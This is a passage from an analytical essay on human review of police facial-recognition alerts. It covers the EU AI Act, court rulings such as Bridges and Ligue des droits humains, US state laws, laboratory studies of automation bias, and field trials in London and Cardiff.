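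The judge has authority and independence, but approves an operation, usually before anyone has walked past the cameras, so there is no match to examine. The judge must consider the harm that the police hope to prevent and the consequences for everyone's rights. Error rates are relevant to those consequences, but Article 5 does not require police to supply them. Once the cameras are running, officers alone decide whether each alert is right, though Article 5 forbids any decision with adverse legal effects that rests solely on the system's output.

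Article 5 requires national regulators to report each year how many authorisation decisions judges and other authorities made, and with what results. These figures should show how often judges refuse applications, which is more than most countries publish about warrants, but not whether they refused the right ones. The Commission reviewed the Act in May 2026 and concluded that it was too early to assess how the prohibitions were working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

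When police use retrospective facial recognition in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender, Article 26(10) will require them to get approval beforehand or request it within 48 hours. A judge or an administrative authority can give approval. Unlike Article 5, Article 26(10) does not require the administrative authority to be independent, but a court must be able to review its decision.

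However, police need no approval to initially identify a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search for the burglar in the first section fits this description, so the most ordinary use of retrospective search seems to fall outside the approval rule.

Even when the exception applies, police must document each use in the police file, show that record to regulators on request, and submit annual reports. This would make parallel construction harder, because an investigator who hid the search from the court would also have to leave it out of the file. But Article 26(10) gives access to regulators and does not mention the defence.

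One of the Act's bans effectively requires the human reviewer to have evidence from a source other than the software. Police may not use software to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. They may use it to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, but only if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. An officer who merely approves the software's score would not meet this condition, which is close to a legal requirement of corroboration.

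### Rulings on passenger data and live cameras

The CJEU has gone furthest in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to an EU system for screening air passengers. The directive behind the system requires airlines to send booking data to national police units, which search it for wanted people and for patterns associated with terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that a person must individually review every positive match.

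The court noted that reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of every six people it identified. This is some of the best evidence that compulsory review can change outcomes, since all those people would otherwise have gone forward as suspects. But the figure covers only the errors that reviewers caught, so it doesn't show how many wrong matches they passed or how many right ones they rejected.

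The court upheld the directive but concluded that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check, as quoted in a May 2023 essay on Verfassungsblog. Countries must therefore give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound. The units must keep records so that they and others can check their work. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the reviewer's conclusion prevails. A judge who hears a passenger's challenge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them.

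These requirements about information and authority are unusually specific, but the ruling sets no minimum number of errors that reviewers must catch, and the reviewers work in the unit that ran the search. Its main sanction bars the police unit from passing on a match that fails the review.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and the court reasoned that criteria the software rewrites are not determined in advance. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the court's broader objection that, because AI is opaque, nobody may be able to tell why a program flagged a particular passenger, who would then have no effective remedy in court.

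The first argument would not exclude most facial recognition, because developers normally fix a network's settings before police use it. The second argument could exclude it, because nobody can explain an individual face match. But the second argument is hard to reconcile with *Florida v. Harris*, where controlled tests were enough to trust a drug dog's alert and nobody had to explain how the dog reached it.

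The difference between the two kinds of flag may justify part of this disagreement. Someone whom software has wrongly matched to a burglar's picture can show that he was elsewhere. A passenger whose booking fits a suspicious pattern cannot show that the alert is wrong in this way, because the booking does fit. To argue that the pattern is a poor sign of crime, the passenger has to know what it is. Reasons therefore seem more important for pattern alerts, whereas good test results may be enough for a face match that police can check against other evidence.

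England's Court of Appeal considered the value of a human check in *Bridges* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to South Wales Police scanning his face with live cameras in Cardiff. The court found the practice unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential.

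The force relied on officers to check each match before anyone acted. The judges accepted that this was a safeguard, but pointed out that people also make mistakes, particularly with strangers' faces. Even with this check, equality law still required the force to investigate the software itself. Under *Bridges*, part of the defenders' argument therefore fails, at least in England and Wales. The National Physical Laboratory's later tests provided the kind of evidence that had been missing.

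The court in *Bridges* did not set a standard for the officers, and its remedy was to declare that the force had acted unlawfully. Forces have since revised their policies and expanded their use of the cameras. Ritchie and Gray's article for the University of Reading reports that the government announced the expansion to 50 vans before its 12-week public consultation had ended. A dedicated law on police facial recognition was still only a proposal in early 2026. Until Parliament passes one, the limits come from *Bridges*, general data protection and equality law, and police guidance.

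### American limits on face matches

The United States has no national equivalent of the AI Act. More than a dozen states have passed laws on facial recognition, drones or licence-plate readers, according to The Spokesman-Review. Several of them, including Maine, Washington, Alabama, Colorado and Maryland, bar police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. An officer in those states must have other evidence before making an arrest or applying for a warrant.

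The effect of a "sole basis" rule depends on what other evidence counts. Suppose a detective puts the software's top candidate in a photo line-up and a shop assistant picks him out. The detective now has two pieces of evidence, but the second is not independent of the first, because a resemblance that misled the software could easily mislead an honest witness too. Maryland's 2024 law handles this better than a simple "sole basis" rule because it requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. Detroit accepted limits on line-ups when it settled a wrongful-arrest case.

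Washington's 2020 law covers more of the five conditions. Trained people with authority to change a decision must give it "meaningful human review" if it has serious legal effects. Suppliers must enable outsiders to test the software's accuracy and whether its performance differs between demographic groups. Police must also tell defendants before trial if they used facial recognition on them, which gives the defence a chance to question the match.

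In 2022, Virginia took a different approach by requiring facial recognition software to score at least 98% for true positives in a federal evaluation, with little variation between demographic groups. The law set a performance standard for the software but not for the person reviewing the match. A true-positive score measures how often a system finds people who are in the database, so it is a poor guide to how many strangers the system will flag.

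Virginia's law also kept face matches out of the affidavits that police use to establish probable cause. Under such a rule, police must persuade the judge with other evidence, which should prevent warrants based on a match alone. But the judge may never learn that software chose the suspect. Without knowing that, the judge cannot properly assess corroborating evidence such as a line-up identification, because the witness may have picked someone who only looks like the culprit.

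The penalties for breaking these state laws vary. The most direct check is for a judge to refuse a warrant when the affidavit contains only a match, but this works only if the police state honestly in the affidavit where the other evidence came from. A violation usually doesn't settle whether a trial court must exclude the evidence.

### The case for presence rules

The table compares the main rules with the five conditions of substantive review.

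| Rule | Information | Competence | Time | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No rule | No rule | No rule | Right to human intervention | Reviewer works for the police |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The tool's limits and how to read its output | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary support" | Power to override | Two separate checks of face matches, but countries can exempt police |
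| AI Act, Article 5 | Evidence that the operation is necessary | No rule | No rule on time for each review | Binding refusal | Judge or independent authority |
| EU passenger data ruling | Objective criteria for judging a match | No set standard | No rule | Reviewer's conclusion prevails | Reviewer works in the unit that ran the search |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No set list | No set standard | No rule | Involvement must be "meaningful" | Reviewer can work for the police |
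| Washington state law | Training on the tool | Training | No rule | Power to change the decision | Reviewer can work for the police |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for the reviewer or a minimum time for each review. But a rule that requires a human to be present still identifies someone who has to answer for the decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed the instructions. A wrongly arrested person can ask the officer who verified a match, but not the software, what he looked at and why he accepted it.

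Presence rules are also fairly easy to enforce. An auditor can check a log for two names without knowing whether any of the matches were right. New York's inspector general could report missing supervisory reviews because the NYPD's software recorded whether a review had taken place. Even there, the written rule was ambiguous, which made a violation harder to prove, so a presence rule has to be precise.

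Performance is much harder to measure in ordinary police work. Officers may never learn whether a candidate they rejected was the culprit. Errors can also be too rare to judge individual reviewers by. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from live facial recognition in 2024–25, so most officers who dealt with alerts that year would not have seen a false one. If a law punished officers for each wrong match they accepted, they might protect themselves by rejecting correct matches too.

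Planted cases, such as the candidate lists with known answers suggested earlier, would avoid some of these problems. A police force could leave the culprit out of some lists and publish the proportions of wrong faces its operators accepted and right faces they rejected. The law would have to require someone outside the force to choose the pictures, because managers could otherwise improve the results by choosing easy ones. These lists would still test only the comparison of faces. To test a detective's corroboration, an auditor would have to reopen a sample of real cases and check whether the other evidence was independent of the match.

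## Experiments on people who check a machine's answer

Psychologists already run tests like these, with known answers, but mostly on paid volunteers and rarely on police officers. Participants usually see two photographs of strangers and the software's conclusion, then decide whether the photographs show the same person. This is much like what an officer beside a live camera does with an alert, but quite different from what a detective does to check an alibi.

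People find it hard to match faces even without software. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) put typical error rates at 10–20% for good pictures and above 30% for pictures that vary as much as those in real use.

### How a label changes the answer

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), participants saw pairs of faces, each with a label supposedly from a recognition system. The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. Participants did better when the label was right than when it was wrong or unresolved. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that these participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

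People seem to keep looking at the faces even after they are given an answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers saw a decision supposedly made by a computer, some saw one supposedly made by a person, and some saw none. Seeing a decision moved ratings by a full step on the scale, but volunteers were just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones with a decision as without.

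Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, separates these two things. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion, c, measures how much resemblance the person demands before answering "same". Both come from the hit rate H (how often the person says "same" to a matching pair) and the false-alarm rate F (how often the person says "same" to two different people):

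d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. Take someone with a d′ of 1.6, which is typical of unaided volunteers in Carragher and Hancock's experiments. With a neutral criterion of 0, this person accepts 79% of matching pairs and 21% of non-matching ones. If a "same" label lowers the criterion to −0.5, the figures rise to 90% and 38%. The person looks just as carefully as before but accepts nearly twice as many wrong matches. (The size of this shift is invented for illustration.)

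Howard and colleagues also found that the label influenced volunteers equally whether they thought it came from a computer or a person, even though they trusted face matching by people less. This matters for the AI Act's rule that two people must separately verify a match, because a second officer who sees the first officer's answer is likely to lean towards it, as the first did towards the software's.

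### Better than alone, worse than the software

The labels in these early experiments were fictitious and often wrong, and neither experiment measured how well the same people did without help. Carragher and Hancock addressed both problems in five experiments with British adults. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the computer's verdict on the screen. The verdicts came from a real face-matching network, but it made no mistakes on the test, so the researchers reversed some of its answers, usually those closest to its threshold. They told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

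| Computer's verdicts | Computer alone | People alone | People with the computer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor computer, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor computer, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
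| Errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate computer improved people's scores, but each group that had one still scored lower on average than the computer alone. People who had a poor computer scored well above it, but no better than they had alone. In the first row, participants got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the computer got two wrong. So the average participant must have overruled at least a dozen correct verdicts, despite knowing that the computer was right 97.6% of the time.

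People also accepted some of the computer's wrong answers. In that experiment, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on matching pairs and 15 points on non-matching ones, compared with accuracy on the same pairs without the computer's answer. The drop on non-matching pairs is more worrying for police work, because in those cases the computer had identified two different people as the same person.

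In the most telling test, the researchers gave participants wrong computer verdicts on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Accuracy on these pairs fell, though by less than on the hard ones. The researchers had expected participants to catch the errors and so do better than the computer.

These participants seem to have noticed when a computer was unreliable in general, even if nobody told them, but could not tell which of its answers were wrong. "Cognitive surrender", the term that Vagle borrowed for people who let AI replace their judgement, doesn't describe this behaviour well, because people who had surrendered would have matched the computer's score even when it was poor. However, participants saw only a verdict and at most a number, so these experiments can't show how well people resist the several fluent paragraphs of reasons that a language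 model can give an officer.

Trust makes the trade-off sharper. Hua and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who trusted the software more, relative to their own ability, benefited more from it. That is unsurprising when the software is much better than they are, because someone who accepted every verdict would score exactly as well as the software, though they would catch none of its errors.

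In most of these experiments half the pairs did not match, but wrong matches are much rarer in some real settings. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed Londoners 160 pairs, of which only 16 did not match, and used a system that got every pair right. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups improved by similar amounts, but nobody scored 100%, which they could have done by agreeing with the system every time.

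People who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match" than people who saw scores, and so missed more of the impostors. Their confidence also rose by the same amount whether the pair was easy or borderline for the system, while people with scores gained less confidence on borderline pairs. A further 111 people who saw no computer output leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict-only group. Rare mismatches seem to produce this tendency even without a verdict, and the scores reduced it.

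In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, cited by Mueller and colleagues, participants compared pairs of faces. They missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when a tenth were. Wrong alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras are even rarer, at about 0.5% of the total. An officer who has seen a hundred correct alerts in a row may therefore struggle to notice the first wrong one.

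### Candidate lists and trained staff

The opposite problem is more common in a retrospective search, because most faces on a candidate list show the wrong person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, reproduced the check that Australian passport staff use to detect fraud. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. For adults, the earlier photograph was nearly ten years old on average.

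Thirty-six students, judging adult faces, were right about only 45% of the lists. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary, they found the applicant in about 45% of the lists that included the applicant, and correctly rejected about 45% of the lists that did not. At those rates, if the applicant were in 100 lists and absent from another 100, the students would correctly identify the applicant in 45 of the first group and pick out a stranger in 55 of the second. More than half of the people picked out would therefore be the wrong person, even before counting strangers chosen from lists that included the applicant.

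The hypothetical investigator in the earlier worked example kept 95% of the right candidates, which looks high compared with these results. A detective with a clear still and a recent custody photograph might do better than the students, but blurred footage from a shop camera would make the task harder.

White's team gave the test to 24 passport officers who used the software in their daily work, and the officers did no better than untrained people. But seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces in detail, outperformed the other groups by 20 percentage points. This sample is small, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the examiners' training from the effect of how they were selected.

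In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of service or training, which is a reason to test operators before giving them the job. Police forces are also interested in "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, but according to *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026), nobody has definitively established how much better than average they are.

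The layout of the screen can matter too. The Italian police's system always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, from a database of more than 10 million images. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) built a copy of the system and tested it on 180 untrained people. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it among the 50 candidates, and could put any candidate beside the original.

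When the lists did not include the person, participants who saw a whole grid of faces at a time wrongly picked someone in 28% of them, compared with about 40% for those who saw four faces or one face at a time. The percentages shown to participants had no significant effect on accuracy. However, each combination of layout and instructions had only 20 participants, and the initial five-second viewing made the task partly a memory test, whereas an operator has the picture on the screen.

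### When the answer fits a suspicion

A reviewer can also go wrong by following the software selectively. In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers followed a system's advice when it fitted their own judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it matches a stereotype.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) showed how a prior belief can affect a face comparison. The researchers asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners in two robbery cases. Each case had a real surveillance picture and three candidates, all lookalikes whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent.

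In one case the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated whoever had the 98 as most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for whoever had the 84. Yet the scores did not affect which candidate they finally chose. Of those who chose someone, about a third picked each candidate.

In the other case, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison during the robbery, and the third as a military veteran. Among the 84 participants who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the similar crimes, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran, so a description unrelated to a man's face roughly doubled his risk of being falsely identified.

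The contrast suggests that a story about someone's past influences people more than a number does, though Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that race could explain the difference. The score case used White faces and the biography case used Black faces. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race.

Deference and selective following make review ineffective in different ways. If an investigator defers to the machine and accepts every match, the approval adds no information, like the approval of the judge who followed the investigator in the earlier worked example.

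An investigator who follows the software selectively rejects matches based on who seems like a criminal, so the wrong matches they accept are mainly of people who already seemed suspicious. This can look like conscientious work because the investigator may reject many matches. A man with two old robbery convictions would get very little protection from the review, though someone with a clean record might benefit.

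An auditor who counts how often officers overrule the software could therefore detect deference but not selective following. The CJEU's test in SCHUFA, whether the decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score, has the same limitation. To detect selective following, the auditor would have to compare how often officers accept wrong matches for different groups of people.

A detective can reasonably consider previous convictions, because they may make someone a likelier suspect. The convictions become a problem when they influence the comparison of faces. The detective may then present the convictions and the operator's match to a judge as independent evidence, even though the convictions helped produce the match.

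### What a detective has that a volunteer lacks

In nearly all these experiments, participants see only the faces and the computer's output, and cannot look for corroboration. We can therefore learn a good deal about operators from the results, but much less about detectives. An operator's wrong match may not lead to an arrest if the detective checks it properly. The volunteers were also paid only a few pounds or dollars, and their answers could not send anyone to jail.

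In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, about 22 people chose a man even though the screen showed that he was in prison at the time of the crime. He is the closest thing in these experiments to a suspect with an alibi, but the result doesn't show that detectives ignore alibis as readily. The researchers suspect that many participants noticed the prison record but missed the dates, and only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a simple attention check.

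Professional experience does not seem to remove the underlying bias, though. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. In another, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Other researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longest on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match.

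Detectives may also have more time. Hua and colleagues showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, along with verdicts from software that was right 92.3% of the time. The software improved people's scores most when they had only two seconds. But its wrong verdicts reduced accuracy even when people had ten seconds, though they normally need only five or six for this task. Naser and colleagues found that participants who made more side-by-side comparisons tended to do slightly worse, perhaps because people who struggled checked more often. A different kind of evidence would help detectives more than extra minutes with the same two pictures.

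### Which safeguards help

Telling reviewers more about the software is the easiest safeguard, and the AI Act relies on it when it requires overseers to understand a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. But in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people who knew the computer's exact accuracy did no better than people who did not. Warning people to disregard the output also failed in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment. In Naser's experiment, such a warning led people who saw one face at a time to make far more side-by-side comparisons, but it did not make them more accurate.

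Similarity scores, about the simplest explanation a face-matching system can offer, have had mixed results. They did not improve overall accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's experiments or in Mueller's, but they helped Mueller's participants recognise borderline verdicts and avoid leaning towards "match". That is useful to an officer who handles one alert at a time, as at a live camera. For candidate lists, Stewart and Kukucka would rather hide the scores, shuffle the faces and remove any criminal history. They also recommend showing candidates one at a time, based on research into eyewitness line-ups. Naser's results suggest otherwise, so a police force should test the layout before adopting it.

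Green's suggestion that reviewers make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's answer sounds promising but has little evidence behind it. Participants in both Hua's and Mueller's experiments did this and were still less accurate than the software on average. Neither experiment included a group that saw the software's answer first, so they cannot show how much the order helped. Deciding first also has limits, because the lean towards "match" in Mueller's experiment appeared even in the answers people gave before seeing the software's verdict on that pair. A written first answer is still a useful record, because a judge or defence lawyer can see whether the operator changed it afterwards.

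The design study *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) suggests sending people only the cases that the software scores with low confidence, since its errors cluster around its decision threshold. This would save reviewers time, but nobody would check the errors that the software makes with high confidence.

Better evidence supports making the judgements separately and combining them afterwards. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which a weighted average of independent human and software judgements was more accurate than either alone, and in which averages across several people were more accurate than the best individual. In an office, a second reviewer would judge without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided. None of the experiments described here tested such a review on real police searches, but Howard's finding about labels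 from other people gives good reason to expect that hiding the first answer would matter.

Separate judgements help less when people and software make the same mistakes. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on each pair of faces with the software's similarity scores. For matching pairs the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to do worse on the pairs that the software scored as less similar. For pairs showing different people it was only −0.27. People may therefore have more to contribute when the faces belong to different people, which is the case that matters to an innocent suspect, although the weaker correlation does not show how often they would catch a false match.

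The planted cases suggested earlier would measure whether any of these safeguards works. Stewart and Kukucka point out that every face on an ordinary candidate list is a potential suspect, so nobody can tell straight away that an operator has chosen wrongly. They propose adding similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. Suppose planted faces make up a fifth of the wrong faces on an operator's lists and are as plausible as the rest. If the operator picks a planted face in 4% of searches, they are picking a wrong face, planted or not, in about 20% of searches.

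Planted alerts might also keep officers attentive at live cameras. This is an inference from laboratory experiments, in which people miss fewer mismatches when mismatches are common. An officer could stop someone in the street because of a planted alert, so somebody would have to cancel each one after the officer recorded a decision and before the officer acted on it.

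## What investigators do with automated flags in the field

Officers using live facial recognition have a harder job than the volunteers in those experiments, because they must also find the person in a crowd, and a mistake can lead them to stop the wrong person. Two research teams observed officers during Britain's first long trials. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six of ten test deployments in London, between June 2018 and February 2019. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes) adds results from South Wales, where Cardiff University researchers spent 35 hours observing officers in 2017 and 2018. South Wales Police paid for the Cardiff research, while the London study had outside funding.

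### Twenty-two stops in London

Each alert in London showed officers in a control room the passer-by's face and the watchlist photograph it resembled. The officers decided whether the match was credible "on the balance of probability". If they thought it was, they radioed a description to colleagues nearby, who stopped the person and asked for proof of identity.

The six deployments produced 42 alerts that officers were in a position to act on.

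| Place (two deployments each) | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 matches, and 14 of the 22 people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist. Nobody checked who the 16 rejected people were, and some of them may have been wanted. Even if every rejection was right, officers caught only about half of the wrong alerts (16 out of 30), compared with 90% for the hypothetical investigator in the earlier worked example.

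The identity check in the street caught the other 14 errors. Most people showed a document, and officers could scan the fingerprints of those who did not. Documents and fingerprints are independent of the face match, so they could corroborate it, but only after the police had stopped somebody. One man in Stratford had to show identification twice within minutes, because other officers had already questioned him near a knife detector. If someone refused a fingerprint scan, as happened in Romford, officers could arrest them and take them to a police station.

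Officers also cannot tell from comparing faces whether a watchlist entry is up to date. Two of the eight correct matches relied on out-of-date entries. In Soho, officers stopped someone over an offence that the courts had apparently dealt with, then arrested them for a lesser one. In Romford, they stopped someone who was no longer wanted. Staff had to assemble each entry by hand from several databases, which made it hard to keep the watchlist current.

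### The presumption to intervene

At every briefing, officers heard that an alert alone was never enough to confirm an identity. At two briefings they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded" or "very accurate, despite misinformation". They accepted every alert they could act on until midway through the third deployment, when someone in the control room noticed that the watchlist picture for one alert showed a much older woman. Rejections became more common after that.

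Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", which arose partly from how the police organized the work. Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave them time to think without losing sight of the person. But every time they did this, the police tried to stop the person, even if the control room later rejected the match. When officers in the van disagreed, their policy was to go ahead with the stop. In South Wales, disagreements did not always lead to a stop.

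Street officers' handheld devices in Romford had a similar effect. The force had intended them partly as a second check on matches that the control room had accepted, but alerts reached the control room and the street officers at the same moment. The handhelds also showed matches that scored below the system's threshold of 0.55. Street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often acted on matches it had rejected.

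A second reviewer makes wrong stops rarer only if both reviewers have to agree. Suppose two officers judge independently, and each accepts 10% of wrong matches. If both must accept a match before a stop, 1% of wrong matches will lead to a stop. If either officer can order a stop alone, 19% will. The AI Act's rule on separate verification requires both to agree, whereas practice in Romford had gradually shifted to letting either officer order a stop alone.

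Street officers with handhelds made the final decision to stop someone at least five times on the last day in Romford. Two of the people they stopped were wanted, including one whose match the control room had rejected. The other three were stopped by mistake. One was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed he was the wrong person. The control room later judged the match not credible.

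The correct stop that went against the control room shows that careful reviewers can also be wrong. Similarly, in Soho, one officer was concluding that an age difference ruled out a match while a colleague had already left the van and found the wanted man. A force that waits for its reviewers to finish will stop fewer innocent people but miss some wanted people.

Officers filtered the software's suspects and also found their own. On the first day in Romford they arrested eight people, only two of them because of an alert from the cameras. Another had hidden his face as he passed, so an officer checked him with a handheld device and found that he was wanted for a serious offence. Officers arrested three more for drug offences after they avoided the cameras or ran away near them. The remaining two were suspected shoplifters from a nearby shopping centre. The police had presented the trial as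 something people could avoid, but officers could treat avoidance as suspicious. A record of how many alerts officers reject would leave out the six arrests that did not result from alerts.

### Ninety-seven per cent rejected in Cardiff

Human review removed far more flags in Cardiff. Around the Champions League football final in 2017, the South Wales system produced 2,632 alerts in four days. Officers judged 78 credible and discarded the other 97%. Many of the watchlist photographs were poor, since they came from several countries' police forces and some showed people squinting, smiling or turning their heads.

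This is strong evidence that an investigator's review can change outcomes. Like the staff who check EU passenger data, Cardiff's officers rejected most of what the software flagged, and without their review the police would have had over 2,500 more alerts to act on. But the figures do not show how many of the 78 accepted matches were right, or whether any rejected ones were.

Officers in South Wales accepted a larger share of alerts at later events. They accepted 80 of the remaining 268, or about 30%, which is still only half the London rate. The share varied widely, from none of five alerts at one concert to all six at another. Better alerts may explain some of the increase, because the force improved its photographs, received a new algorithm midway through the trial, and eventually raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59.

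### Time, screens and the cost of saying no

The number of alerts is one likely reason for the difference between Cardiff and London. Cardiff's officers could not have stopped 2,632 people, so they had to choose which alerts to act on. They also saw so many bad matches that rejecting one was routine. In London, a team of officers waited for alerts that seldom came. On the second day in Stratford, they got one alert in ten hours, for a woman who resembled someone listed for serious firearms offences. The control room accepted the match, but it was wrong. Fussey and colleagues suggest that officers can welcome a rare alert after a long, dull shift, which gives them a reason to act on it.

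Operators in Cardiff became bored and frustrated with large numbers of wrong, low-scoring matches. One officer in South Wales lost confidence in the system because his van was producing nothing useful, while colleagues elsewhere in the city centre were making arrests using theirs. As in the laboratory, general distrust of a system does not help people spot its particular mistakes, and officers who get used to dismissing alerts may well dismiss correct ones too.

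The time available to check an alert also depended on where officers stood. In Stratford, the officers making stops were so close to the cameras that a person would reach them within seconds of an alert. Moving them further away would have given the control room longer to think, but made it easier to lose the person. Equipment failures also used up time. When the radio and tablets failed in Soho, an officer who had decided almost instantly ran after a man across most of Leicester Square. A later look at the pictures showed that the man on the watchlist had moles and differently coloured eyes. Two more minutes with the photographs might have prevented that stop, although the laboratory results suggest that extra time does not help with every pair of faces.

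The screen showed similarity scores as well as faces. South Wales Police trained its operators to ignore the scores, but they often read high ones aloud, and in London a high score sometimes settled the decision to stop someone. Some officers also considered the offence the person was wanted for. In South Wales, colours on each alert marked the person's status, with red for someone who might be dangerous. A red label is useful to the officer who has to approach the suspect, but it is not evidence that the faces match. Operators could be shown the label only after they have compared the faces.

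If an officer rejects a correct match, someone wanted for a violent crime may walk away. If the officer accepts a wrong match, the usual result is a short conversation and an apology, and the stranger is affected more than the officer. Officers who reason this way will accept doubtful matches, especially when colleagues are free to make the stop. Cardiff's officers had more reason to be selective because each stop took a team away from the next alert. During a boxing match there, two alerts came at nearly the same time, and no team was free to deal with both.

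### Better alerts, with little sign of better review

In the London trials, officers stopped 22 people, only eight of whom had been correctly identified. By 2024–25, about 99.5% of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts were correct. Most of this improvement must have come from steps that take place before an officer sees an alert.

Fussey and Murray list the similarity score for every alert in the Soho and Romford trials. All nine people wrongly stopped scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight people correctly identified scored at least 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but missed two correct matches. It is easy to find a threshold that works well after seeing the results, and 37 alerts is a small sample. Still, officers had reason to rely on high scores, and a manager could have prevented most of the mistakes by raising the threshold.

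There is much less evidence that officers have become better at catching errors. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the ten false alerts in 2024–25 led to no arrests, and police did not stop four of the people involved. Officers therefore screened out at most four of the ten false alerts before a stop, compared with at most half in the trials. Ten cases are too few to show a change in either direction. Eight of the ten people were Black, so any protection from officers' review matters most to Black Londoners.

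The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from deployments in the same year, so many correct alerts did not lead to an arrest. A match can identify the right person and still give the police no grounds for arrest, as the out-of-date entry in Romford showed.

More recent figures are similar, though they come mainly from the force itself. In its statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, it reported 12 false alerts in a year among more than three million faces. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had mistaken for his brother, and the campaigner Silkie Carlo had brought the case. In *R (Thompson and Carlo)* (2026), the High Court stressed that it was deciding whether the police had acted lawfully, not judging the merits of the technology. The force's victory is therefore little evidence of how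 well officers check alerts.

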